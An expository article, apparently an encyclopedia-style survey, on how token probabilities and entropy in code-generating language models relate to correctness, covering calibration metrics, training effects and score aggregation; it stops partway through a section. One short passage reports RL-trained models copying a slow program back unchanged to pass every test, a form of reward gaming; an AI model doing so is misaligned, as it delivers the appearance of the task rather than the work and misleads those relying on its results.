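# Token-level uncertainty in code generation and the trustworthiness of unfinished output

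## How a model writes code token by token, and how its confidence is scored

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and source code to predict how a text continues. Programmers use these models to complete lines in an editor, write functions from descriptions and repair faulty programs. The model writes code in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities show whether the model had one likely choice or several. Researchers who study token-level uncertainty want to know whether they also show where the code is likely to be wrong. If so, a developer could keep some parts of a program before the model has written the rest. Testing this requires a definition of correct code and a way to score confidence against it.

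### From prefix to next token

A token is often part of a word, a symbol such as `>=` or a stretch of indentation. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Each new token depends on the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, go through the computation. The network condenses the prefix into a list of numbers, the hidden vector at the last position. It compares that vector with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that may be positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

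$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. The user or the tool sets the temperature, $T$. At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is drawn about a fifth of the time. Many tools first discard unlikely tokens, keeping either the $k$ most probable (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p). The chosen token is added to the end of the prefix, and the process repeats. Ordinary generation only appends, so an early token stays in the prefix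 for everything that follows.

The probability of a whole program $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is therefore a product of conditional steps:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. As Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, drawing one token at a time from the unaltered probabilities gives an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, is not guaranteed to produce the most probable program.

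### Token probability and token entropy

Suppose a developer wants a function that checks whether someone is an adult, and the model has got this far:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    """Return True if age, in whole years, is 18 or more."""
    return age
```

Suppose also that only `>=`, `>`, `==` and `<` have any real chance of being the next token, with invented logits of 3, 2, 0 and −1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 20.086, 7.389, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 28.843. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the middle row below.

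| Temperature | `>=` | `>` | `==` | `<` | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.309 | 0.114 | 0.069 | 1.14 |

Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the token it wrote, given the prefix. At temperature 1, it is 0.70 if the model samples `>=` and 0.26 if it samples `>`. The logits are the same in all three rows, so a token probability means little without the temperature.

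Token entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all possible next tokens at one step. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDec*, a method for choosing tokens during code generation, compute it at each step with Shannon's formula:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the middle row the four terms are 0.252, 0.349, 0.117 and 0.056, and the entropy is 0.77. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if the four were equally likely. (Some authors use logarithms to base 2, which makes every value about 1.44 times larger.)

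Entropy measures the spread of probabilities at a step before the model chooses a token, so it is 0.77 whichever operator the model writes. It also depends on more than the top probability. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, entropy is 0.69 when a single alternative has the other 0.5, and 1.24 when three alternatives share it equally. Computing entropy requires the full set of probabilities, which can be a practical obstacle because some closed models block access to them, as Gros and Devanbu (2025) note in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*.

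For the next token, the model might give `18` a probability of 0.97 after `>=`. After `>`, it might give `18` a probability of 0.60 and `17` a probability of 0.35. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives about 0.68 for `>= 18`, 0.15 for `> 18` and 0.09 for `> 17`. For whole numbers, `>= 18` and `> 17` are equivalent, and only `> 18` is a bug. So whether `>` is correct depends on the number the model writes next.

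A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely a token, line or program is to be correct. For a single token, the score can be its probability. For anything longer, a tool has to combine several values, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest.

### Four meanings of "correct"

As Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability under a language model means typical, not correct. Training fits the model to the text in its training data, and the training objective doesn't measure whether a program works. Correctness has to be judged by an outside standard, and researchers have used four.

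The simplest measure of correctness is exact match, which counts output as correct if it is identical to a reference solution. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, consider this too strict, since code can differ from the reference and still do the same job. They prefer to run the code and count it as correct if it passes all its tests. But there may be too few tests, or the tests may be wrong. A "flaky" test can also pass on one run and fail on another with the same code, so even an exact copy of the reference sometimes fails.

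Another label comes from usage logs, where the question is whether a developer kept the code. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, compare the suggestion with the code the developer ended up with, using

$$\text{preserved ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

where the edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A ratio of 0.5 or more counts as kept. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), on an assistant for the automation language Ansible, has a similar measure called strong acceptance: the user accepted the suggestion and then edited less than half of it. Both measures ask for more than a count of accepted suggestions. Acceptance by itself can come before any check,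 since developers often take a snippet and put off validating it, as *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) notes.

The last label applies to single tokens and is based on a minimal patch, the smallest edit found that makes a failing program pass its tests. Tokens that the patch leaves unchanged count as correct. Gros and Devanbu count a token as unchanged only if it is the same in the patched program and the patch inserts nothing directly before it. The second condition accounts for omissions. A missing `not` has no token to mark as incorrect, so the token after the gap is marked instead. A line or a whole program is correct only if every token in it is correct. If the program already passes, the patch is empty and every token is correct.

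Three versions of the last line of `is_adult` show how these labels differ. The reference is `return age >= 18`, and the tests use ages 5, 18 and 30.

| Suggested line | What the developer does | Exact match | Tests | Kept by developer | Unchanged by minimal patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return age >= 18` | dismisses it and calls a shared library function | yes | pass | no | all tokens |
| `return age > 17` | accepts it and leaves it alone | no | pass | yes | all tokens |
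| `return age > 18` | accepts it and later adds the missing `=` | no | fail | yes | all but one token |

In the last row, the developer fixed a bug by changing one character out of sixteen, so the preserved ratio is 0.94 and the log records a success despite the bug. Without the test for age 18, the same buggy line would pass its tests, there would be nothing to patch, and all its tokens would be labelled "correct". With the test, there are two equally small repairs, changing `>` to `>=` or `18` to `17`, and which token is labelled wrong depends on which repair the researchers happened to find.

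Each of these labels is still useful. An exact match is easy to check, tests come closest to what most people mean by working code, and developers' behaviour covers code that has no tests. Only the patch label shows where in a program the fault is. But a confidence score that does well on one label may do badly on another.

### Calibration and discrimination

Once outputs are labeled correct or incorrect, a confidence score can be evaluated separately for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the observed frequency of correct outputs. If a score is well calibrated, about 70% of the outputs scored at 70% are correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of its absolute values.

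The distinction comes from weather forecasting, where the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists the two among nine attributes of a good forecast (it calls calibration "reliability"). A forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain before every wet day and 50% before every dry one ranks the days perfectly, but the percentages are badly off. If a colleague instead quotes the town's average frequency of rain every morning, the number proves accurate over the years, but it can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella because it is the same every day.

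Which property matters more depends on the use. A developer with time to review five functions out of fifty needs a good ranking and can ignore the absolute values. A fixed threshold, however, relies on those values. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) explains that someone who accepts everything scored 0.8 or higher implicitly assumes that such code is right roughly 80% of the time.

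The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. One sorts the $N$ outputs into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were correct:

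$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$. The result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end, since errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one:

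$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that a weather forecaster could not improve by reporting a probability other than the one they believed, and squared error has that property. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Saying that rain is certain raises the expected score to 0.30, and any other forecast also raises it above 0.21.

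A low Brier score can still mislead, because some outcomes are easy to forecast. The base rate $r$ is the share of all outputs that are correct, and someone who quotes it every time gets a Brier score of $r(1-r)$ without looking at any code. If 90% of outputs are correct, that is 0.09, which looks excellent. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports the Brier skill score next to the plain one for this reason:

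$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the base rate, and a negative value is worse.

Brier's own example had ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time, which works out at a skill score of about 0.55. (His version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the modern formula. The skill score is the same either way.)

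### The scores at work on ten predictions

In an invented example, a model writes ten outputs, five of which pass their tests, so the base rate is 0.5. The model gives five of the ten a confidence of 0.95, and four of those pass. It gives the other five 0.75, and only one passes.

The first group has a gap of $|0.8 - 0.95| = 0.15$ and the second a gap of $|0.2 - 0.75| = 0.55$. Each group holds half the outputs, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.35. For the Brier score, the first group contributes $4 \times 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.9125$ and the second $0.25^2 + 4 \times 0.75^2 = 2.3125$. The total is 3.225, and dividing by the ten outputs gives 0.3225. Predicting the base rate for every output would have scored 0.25, so the skill score is $1 - 0.3225/0.25 = -0.29$.

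By that figure the model's confidence is worse than useless, but it ranks the outputs well. Of the 25 possible pairs of a passing and a failing output, the passing output scores higher in 16 and ties in 8. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of $(16 + 4)/25 = 0.80$.

Replacing the confidences 0.95 and 0.75 with the frequencies observed in the two groups, 0.80 and 0.20, leaves the order unchanged. The AUROC therefore stays the same, but the ECE drops to zero and the skill score rises to 0.36. Researchers often make this kind of correction with Platt scaling, a two-parameter logistic curve. They fit the curve on different outputs from the ones they score, so the correction is never this exact.

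| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own: 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 |
| Rescaled: 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Base rate: 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The bottom row shows a forecaster who always gives the base rate. All ten outputs fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 0.5 and half the outputs are correct, so the ECE is exactly zero. This matches the rescaled model's ECE, even though the forecaster has no skill. Platt scaling can accidentally produce a similar result. When a raw score has little to do with correctness, Platt scaling gives every output nearly the same confidence, and the ECE is misleadingly low. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse and advise checking the skill score after any rescaling.

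The arithmetic shows how much rescaling can achieve. When outputs fall into groups with identical confidence, as here, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = r(1-r) - \text{separation} + \text{miscalibration}$$

Separation is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the base rate, and miscalibration is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and its stated confidence. For the model's own scores, this gives $0.25 - 0.09 + 0.1625 = 0.3225$. Rescaling, which replaces each group's confidence with a better number, can remove the 0.1625 of miscalibration but cannot increase the 0.09 of separation, because separation depends on how well the score sorted the outputs. If separation is near zero, no rescaling will produce skill.

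A skill score can be small and still be useful. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the journalism site 538 reported a score of about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions.

All of these numbers also depend on which outputs the label counts as correct. Suppose two of the four passing outputs in the first group differ in wording from the reference, and the other three passing outputs match it. Under exact match, the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The model's confidence is unchanged, but its ECE rises from 0.35 to 0.55 and its skill score falls from −0.29 to −1.39.

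## What a token's probability does and does not measure in code

During pre-training, the loss at each step is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next in the training text. Because this loss does not depend on whether the code runs, a model can become well calibrated about the next token while its probabilities remain a poor predictor of whether the program works.

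### Calibration for tokens and for programs

The training loss pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose that after a certain kind of prefix, programmers wrote `>=` 60% of the time and `>` 40% of the time. A model that gives `>=` a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.696 at those steps. Changing that probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.673, the minimum. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proving that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction to its confidence would lower its loss. They then assume, plausibly, that pre-training finds the corrections that are easy to learn.

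Spiess and colleagues sorted token predictions from Codex, the 2021 OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, into ten groups by probability. The probabilities closely matched how often the tokens in each group agreed with the original code. But when the researchers tested thousands of whole-line completions, those with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. One GPT-3.5 completion, for a method that clears jobs by tag, had an average token probability of 91% and contained a known bug.

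Newer open models also give similar token probabilities to correct and incorrect programs. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, the average token probability of failing programs was only about 0.01 below that of passing ones. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks make heavier use of software libraries, CodeLlama's failing programs had a higher average than its passing ones, at 0.956 against 0.943. In one pair of CodeLlama solutions with similar confidence, the correct program compares every pair of elements in a list, while the faulty one compares only neighbours. Code that compares neighbours is common, so its tokens can have high probability even when the task requires something else.

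Calibrated token probabilities don't show whether a program works, partly because the code a model learns from includes mistakes. If 40% of programmers wrote `>` where they needed `>=`, a perfectly calibrated model gives the bug a probability of 0.4. Uncertainty also compounds across tokens. A model that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.99 has only a 37% chance of writing exactly that program, though many of the alternatives may work just as well.

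Nakkiran and colleagues found that pre-trained models can be calibrated about the meaning of whole answers as well as about single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. For short answers to trivia and mathematics questions, this share was close to the actual accuracy. Their theory requires the model to be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. For a long program, that would mean predicting how the finished code will behave before writing any of it, so the theory gives little reason to expect calibration for such programs. The researchers did not test code.

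### Why entropy rises

Token entropy is high when several tokens are likely, which can happen for harmless reasons. Suppose that in the function below, the model splits its probability evenly between two names for the counter, and later between two operators.

```python
def count_adults(ages):
    """Count the people aged 18 or more."""
    total = 0             # or: count = 0
    for age in ages:
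        if age >= 18:     # or: if age > 18
            total += 1
    return total
```

Suppose a model is writing a function that should include 18-year-olds. It is equally likely to choose either of two variable names, and later equally likely to write `>` or `>=` before `18`. Entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ at both steps. The function works with either name as long as the model keeps using it, but choosing `>` leaves out every 18-year-old. The two choices lead to four equally likely programs, with a total entropy of 1.39. These programs behave in only two ways, so the entropy over behaviours is 0.69. Half of the model's uncertainty has no effect on the result, and you can't tell which half from the entropy values alone.

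Entropy can also rise because a correct form is rare in the training data. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, asked two models to write seven common operations for graphics chips in six programming languages and code formats. Only the requested format changed between prompts. The averages over the seven operations were:

| Code format | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
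|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.058 | 0.101 |
| HIP | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| SYCL | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| OpenCL | 0.079 | 0.092 |
| Triton | 0.082 | 0.144 |
| TVM IR | 0.099 | 0.160 |

CUDA is Nvidia's widely used language for its chips, and TVM IR is a compiler's internal format that is much rarer in public code. Both models had higher entropy in TVM IR than in CUDA for every operation. But higher entropy did not always mean more errors. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, Qwen3-Coder-Next's first attempts were correct more often in TVM IR than in CUDA (48% versus 13% in one setting). The comparison is uneven because the TVM IR task started from a valid program that the model only had to speed up.

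High token entropy can accompany a request that is incomplete or vague. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to turn plain-English requests into commands for a network switch. Some requests lacked a value, such as the number of the port to monitor, and others described the task vaguely. Missing values correlated with higher entropy on the command's values (rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.54 in most settings, and 0.85 when the prompt included a template of the command). Vague descriptions correlated with higher entropy on the command's keywords (0.36 to 0.54).

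In principle, a tool could use this pattern to decide whether to ask the user for a value or for a clearer description. But the correlation for missing values hardly changed when the researchers supplied those values in the prompt, so the entropy must partly reflect something else about these requests.

The remaining cause is real doubt about the logic, as with the two operators above. Developers would most want to detect this cause, but a single entropy value doesn't distinguish it from the others.

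Low entropy has harmless and harmful causes too. Redko and colleagues also asked models to write CUDA code for inputs of ten different sizes. For matrix multiplication, the same three values of a performance setting appeared in up to 78% of the programs, whatever the input size. The code worked equally well at all sizes, but repeating these familiar values made it up to 1.76 times slower than the best values would have.

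### Where entropy concentrates

He et al., who developed AdaDec, looked for where a model's logic goes wrong. They had DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solve the 164 Python problems in HumanEval and compared the structure of each failing program with a reference solution. A human annotator then marked the token where the program first departed from correct logic. They call this token a drift point, and they found 46.

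| Steps in failing programs | Number | Median entropy | Mean entropy | Middle half of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift points | 46 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 0.63 to 2.01 |
| All other steps | 2,889 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.003 to 0.34 |

Of the 46 drift points, 40 were at the start of a line, where the model might, for example, write `return` instead of `for`. Entropy was much higher at drift points than at other steps, but drift points are so rare that most warnings would still be false. A quarter of the other steps had an entropy above 0.34, so an alarm set at that level would go off at about 720 of them and at no more than 46 drift points. The other steps came from the same failing programs, so the data don't show how often passing programs contain equally uncertain steps.

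In a second test, He and colleagues fed reference solutions to nine models, one token at a time, and recorded where each model ranked the next reference token. The reference token tended to rank lower when entropy was higher, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.52. They then used a larger set of problems to fit an entropy threshold for each model. Below the threshold, the reference token had an average rank of 1.1 to 1.3. Above it, the average was 2.6 to 3.4, excluding cases where the token ranked below 20th. The reference token is often among the first few candidates even when entropy is high, so AdaDec pauses at those steps to compare them. Rank is only a rough guide to correctness, because the reference token can rank lower when the model's first choice is a harmless difference in naming, such as `count` instead of `total`.

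Hardware code has an even sharper divide between certain and uncertain tokens. *EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) measured the entropy of more than 210,000 tokens that a fine-tuned DeepSeek model generated in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. More than 80% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.15, and only a small minority exceeded 0.6. Entropy was low in fixed parts of the grammar, such as module headers, port lists and the closing `endmodule`. It peaked at tokens that determine what the circuit does and when, such as `if` or `posedge`, which makes a circuit respond as a signal rises. The word `begin` could fall in either group, with low entropy where the grammar required it and high entropy where the structure was still open.

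Shi and Gao did not check whether the high-entropy tokens were wrong more often. They trained a model using updates from only those tokens, and it beat the best earlier result on one hardware benchmark by 14.7 percentage points. That suggests the tokens matter, although the training also used a new dataset and reward.

*Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) finds that, in code that depends on the rest of a repository, most errors and uncertainty occur in identifiers and keywords. Keywords made up a larger share of the errors than of the tokens. Uncertainty about an identifier is harder to interpret, because the model may be choosing among several valid names or calling a function that doesn't exist.

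### How further training changes the probabilities

Most coding assistants receive more training after pre-training. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses, often with the same loss as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and its attempts are scored, for instance by running tests. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

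Training a model with a reward changes what its token probabilities measure. Suppose `>=` is right in 60% of some group of tasks and `>` in the rest, and the model can't tell which task is which. The pre-training loss is lowest when the model gives `>=` a probability of 0.6. A reward for passing tests is highest, on average, when the model always writes `>=`. Training on that reward therefore pushes the probability of `>=` close to 1, though it is still right only 60% of the time.

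Nakkiran and colleagues saw the expected difference in three versions of Mistral 7B answering questions. The pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the third, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was clearly miscalibrated.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* compares two models before and after instruction tuning on MBPP+, a set of introductory Python problems. In OpenCoder, the average token probability of failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and their entropy halved from 0.48 to 0.24. Passing programs shifted by a similar amount, so average probability separated the two groups no better than before (AUROC 0.52 before tuning, 0.51 after). DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs also rose, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. A threshold chosen for one version of a model may therefore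 accept many more failing programs in the next, even if the ranking has improved.

Instruction tuning can also go on too long. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), models tuned for 12 or 14 passes through the data had near-zero entropy and produced almost identical code skeletons. Those tuned for 8 or 10 passes kept moderate entropy and performed best.

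Entropy often falls quickly during reinforcement learning, which *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) calls entropy collapse. In a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. But *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) reports that an extra reward for unusual solutions kept entropy higher in three model families. Neither measurement was made on code.

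*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a similar collapse in models trained to speed up slow programs, where the outputs converge on a single degenerate answer. A model that copies the slow program back unchanged passes every test without making the program faster. An answer can therefore be useless even when the model is confident in it and it passes the tests.

Sampling temperature changes the probabilities without any training, as in the `is_adult` example. Probabilities that are calibrated at temperature 1 are overconfident at 0.5, although the ranking of candidates at each step stays the same. A tool can sample at a low temperature and still compute its confidence score from the probabilities at temperature 1, if it has access to them.

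### Which models still expose token probabilities

Anyone running an open-weight model can compute every token probability. Commercial services decide what to return, usually the logarithms of a few probabilities (logprobs). According to a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not offered logprobs for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, since o1-preview in 2024.

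Later GPT-5 versions restored partial access to logprobs. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting logprobs from both models with reasoning switched off, but none when the output had to follow a fixed data format. User tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.4 returned up to 20 candidates per token with reasoning off, while GPT-5.4-mini returned none. These tests stop at GPT-5.4, and access has changed from one version to the next. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's forum, confirmed that Gemini did not yet support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface.

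Even a list of 20 candidate tokens is too short to give an exact entropy. *HepUKE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for particle physics, has to use such a list. If the 20 candidates hold 98% of the probability, the remaining 2% could add as much as 0.31 to the entropy when spread over 100,000 other tokens. That is more than the average entropy of any code format in the graphics-chip comparison.

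## Combining token probabilities into one score for a line or program

A short line of code has a handful of token probabilities, and a program may have hundreds. A tool that must decide whether to show, flag or run the code needs a single score. The formula for combining the probabilities determines how much one low-probability token can lower that score.

### Seven formulas

Suppose a model writes line A, `return age >= 18`, as five tokens, counting the line break, with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.55, 0.99 and 0.97. The least certain token is the operator, `>=`. Line B also has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.90.

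The table scores both lines. $n$ is the number of tokens, $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $H_t$ is the entropy at that step. $K$ is 2 for the two "mean of the $K$" scores. To keep the entropies simple, a single alternative token gets all the remaining probability at each step.

| Score | Formula | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
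| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the $K$ lowest probabilities | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{K\ \text{lowest}} p_t$ | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Mean entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H_t$ | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Mean of the $K$ highest entropies | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{K\ \text{highest}} H_t$ | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every added token, which penalises long programs. A 20-token function with one token at 0.55 and the rest at 0.99 scores 0.45, while a 200-token program with every token at 0.99 scores 0.13.

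The geometric mean removes this penalty by taking the $n$-th root. Its logarithm is the average log-probability, and its reciprocal is perplexity, another common score. But a single low-probability token can have little effect on any mean over all the tokens. In a program of 100 tokens at 0.99, lowering one token to 0.55 moves the arithmetic mean from 0.990 to 0.986 and the geometric mean from 0.990 to 0.984, while the minimum drops from 0.99 to 0.55.

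Lines A and B have almost the same arithmetic mean, although one token in line A was nearly a coin flip. Mean entropy makes line A look more certain than line B. The mean of the two highest entropies reverses that order.

The minimum token probability also tends to fall as the output gets longer. If each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below 0.5, a 20-token function contains such a token 33% of the time and a 200-token program 98% of the time. That token may reflect only a harmless choice between two variable names. Averaging the few lowest probabilities or highest entropies makes the score less sensitive to one such choice.

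While the model is still writing, the product and the minimum of the token probabilities can only stay the same or fall, but the mean can rise again after a low-probability token. This can happen even if that token introduced a bug.

### Focusing on the most uncertain tokens

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues for using only the extreme token probabilities. One wrong operator or index can break a whole program, whereas a reader can usually recover the meaning of a sentence with a wrong word. The paper calls this token fragility. If correctness depends on a few positions, averaging over all of them dilutes the evidence.

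The experiment used five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from four Python benchmarks: 1,000 introductory and 1,000 interview-level problems from APPS, 164 from HumanEval and 500 from MBPP. Each model wrote one program per problem by greedy decoding, and a program counted as correct if it passed the official tests. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four benchmarks.

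| Model | Mean entropy | Highest entropy | Mean of 5 highest | Best sampling baseline | Model's own tests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.738 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.483 | 0.542 | 0.588 | 0.689 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
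| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.764 | 0.791 |

The mean of the five highest token entropies (top-5 entropy) had a higher AUROC than mean entropy on every model, by 0.07 to 0.13. Averaged over models and benchmarks, AUROC rose as $K$, the number of highest entropies included, went from 1 to 5, and then levelled off. The sampling baselines draw ten programs per problem and measure how similar they are to one another. Top-5 entropy needs only one program. It came within 0.004 of the best baseline or beat it on three models, but was 0.10 lower on the other two.

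The same ranking mostly held outside Python. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, top-5 entropy had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69 in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, while mean entropy had 0.51 to 0.62.

On Qwen3-14B, top-5 entropy had an AUROC of 0.716 on code tokens alone but 0.375 on comment tokens alone. The second figure is below chance (0.5), which means correct programs tended to have more uncertain comments than incorrect ones. This may be because a model has many good ways to describe working code, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Removing the comments would not have helped, since using all tokens gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.728.

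The combined score adds two other signals to top-5 entropy. The first is the share of ten tests, written by the model for the problem, that its program passes. The second is how similar the wording is across ten step-by-step plans that the model writes in plain English. Each program is ranked against all the others on each signal, and its combined score is the weighted sum of its three ranks, with a weight of 0.2 for entropy and 0.4 for each of the other two.

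This combination averaged an AUROC of 0.776 over the five models, against 0.696 for the best sampling baseline for each model. The paper describes it as best or tied for best in every pairing of model and benchmark, but in the full results it has the highest AUROC in only 10 of 20 pairings and ties for highest in one more. Much of the gain comes from running code. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, removing the self-written tests lowered the combined AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing entropy lowered it only to 0.746.

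A tool couldn't use the combined score directly on a single new program, because each program's rank depends on the others in the evaluation set. The score is also not a probability of correctness, so it would still need calibration.

### Which token scores carry over to other models and languages

Commercial models show a similar advantage for the extremes. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and three Gemini 2.5 models from 2025 on 1,055 problems in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in the database language SQL. The researchers computed entropy over the few most likely candidates at each step, which suits services that return only a short list. The last row of the table is a sampling method that groups programs by behaviour. All values are AUROC averaged over the five models.

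| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Minimum probability | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mean entropy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Highest entropy | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Functional entropy (11 programs) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Among the scores that need only one program, highest entropy did best in 12 of the 15 pairings of model and language. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python, where highest entropy reached 0.77 and the geometric mean 0.58. Token scores did worse in SQL than in Python. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's constrained syntax may keep token probabilities high whether or not the query is correct.

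The geometric mean's low ECE of 0.015 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python is misleading on its own. The model solved 91% of the problems, and its average token probability happened to be close to that. The Brier score was 0.078, barely better than the 0.082 from predicting 91% for every problem. In SQL, where the same model solved 45% of the problems, the geometric mean's ECE was 0.52.

### Grouping sampled programs by what they do

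Token scores measure a model's uncertainty about the next token, but a model can be sure of each token and still be unsure how to solve the problem. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch between the token level and the problem level. One way to detect uncertainty about the solution is to sample several complete programs for the same prompt. If the programs behave differently, the model has not settled on a solution.

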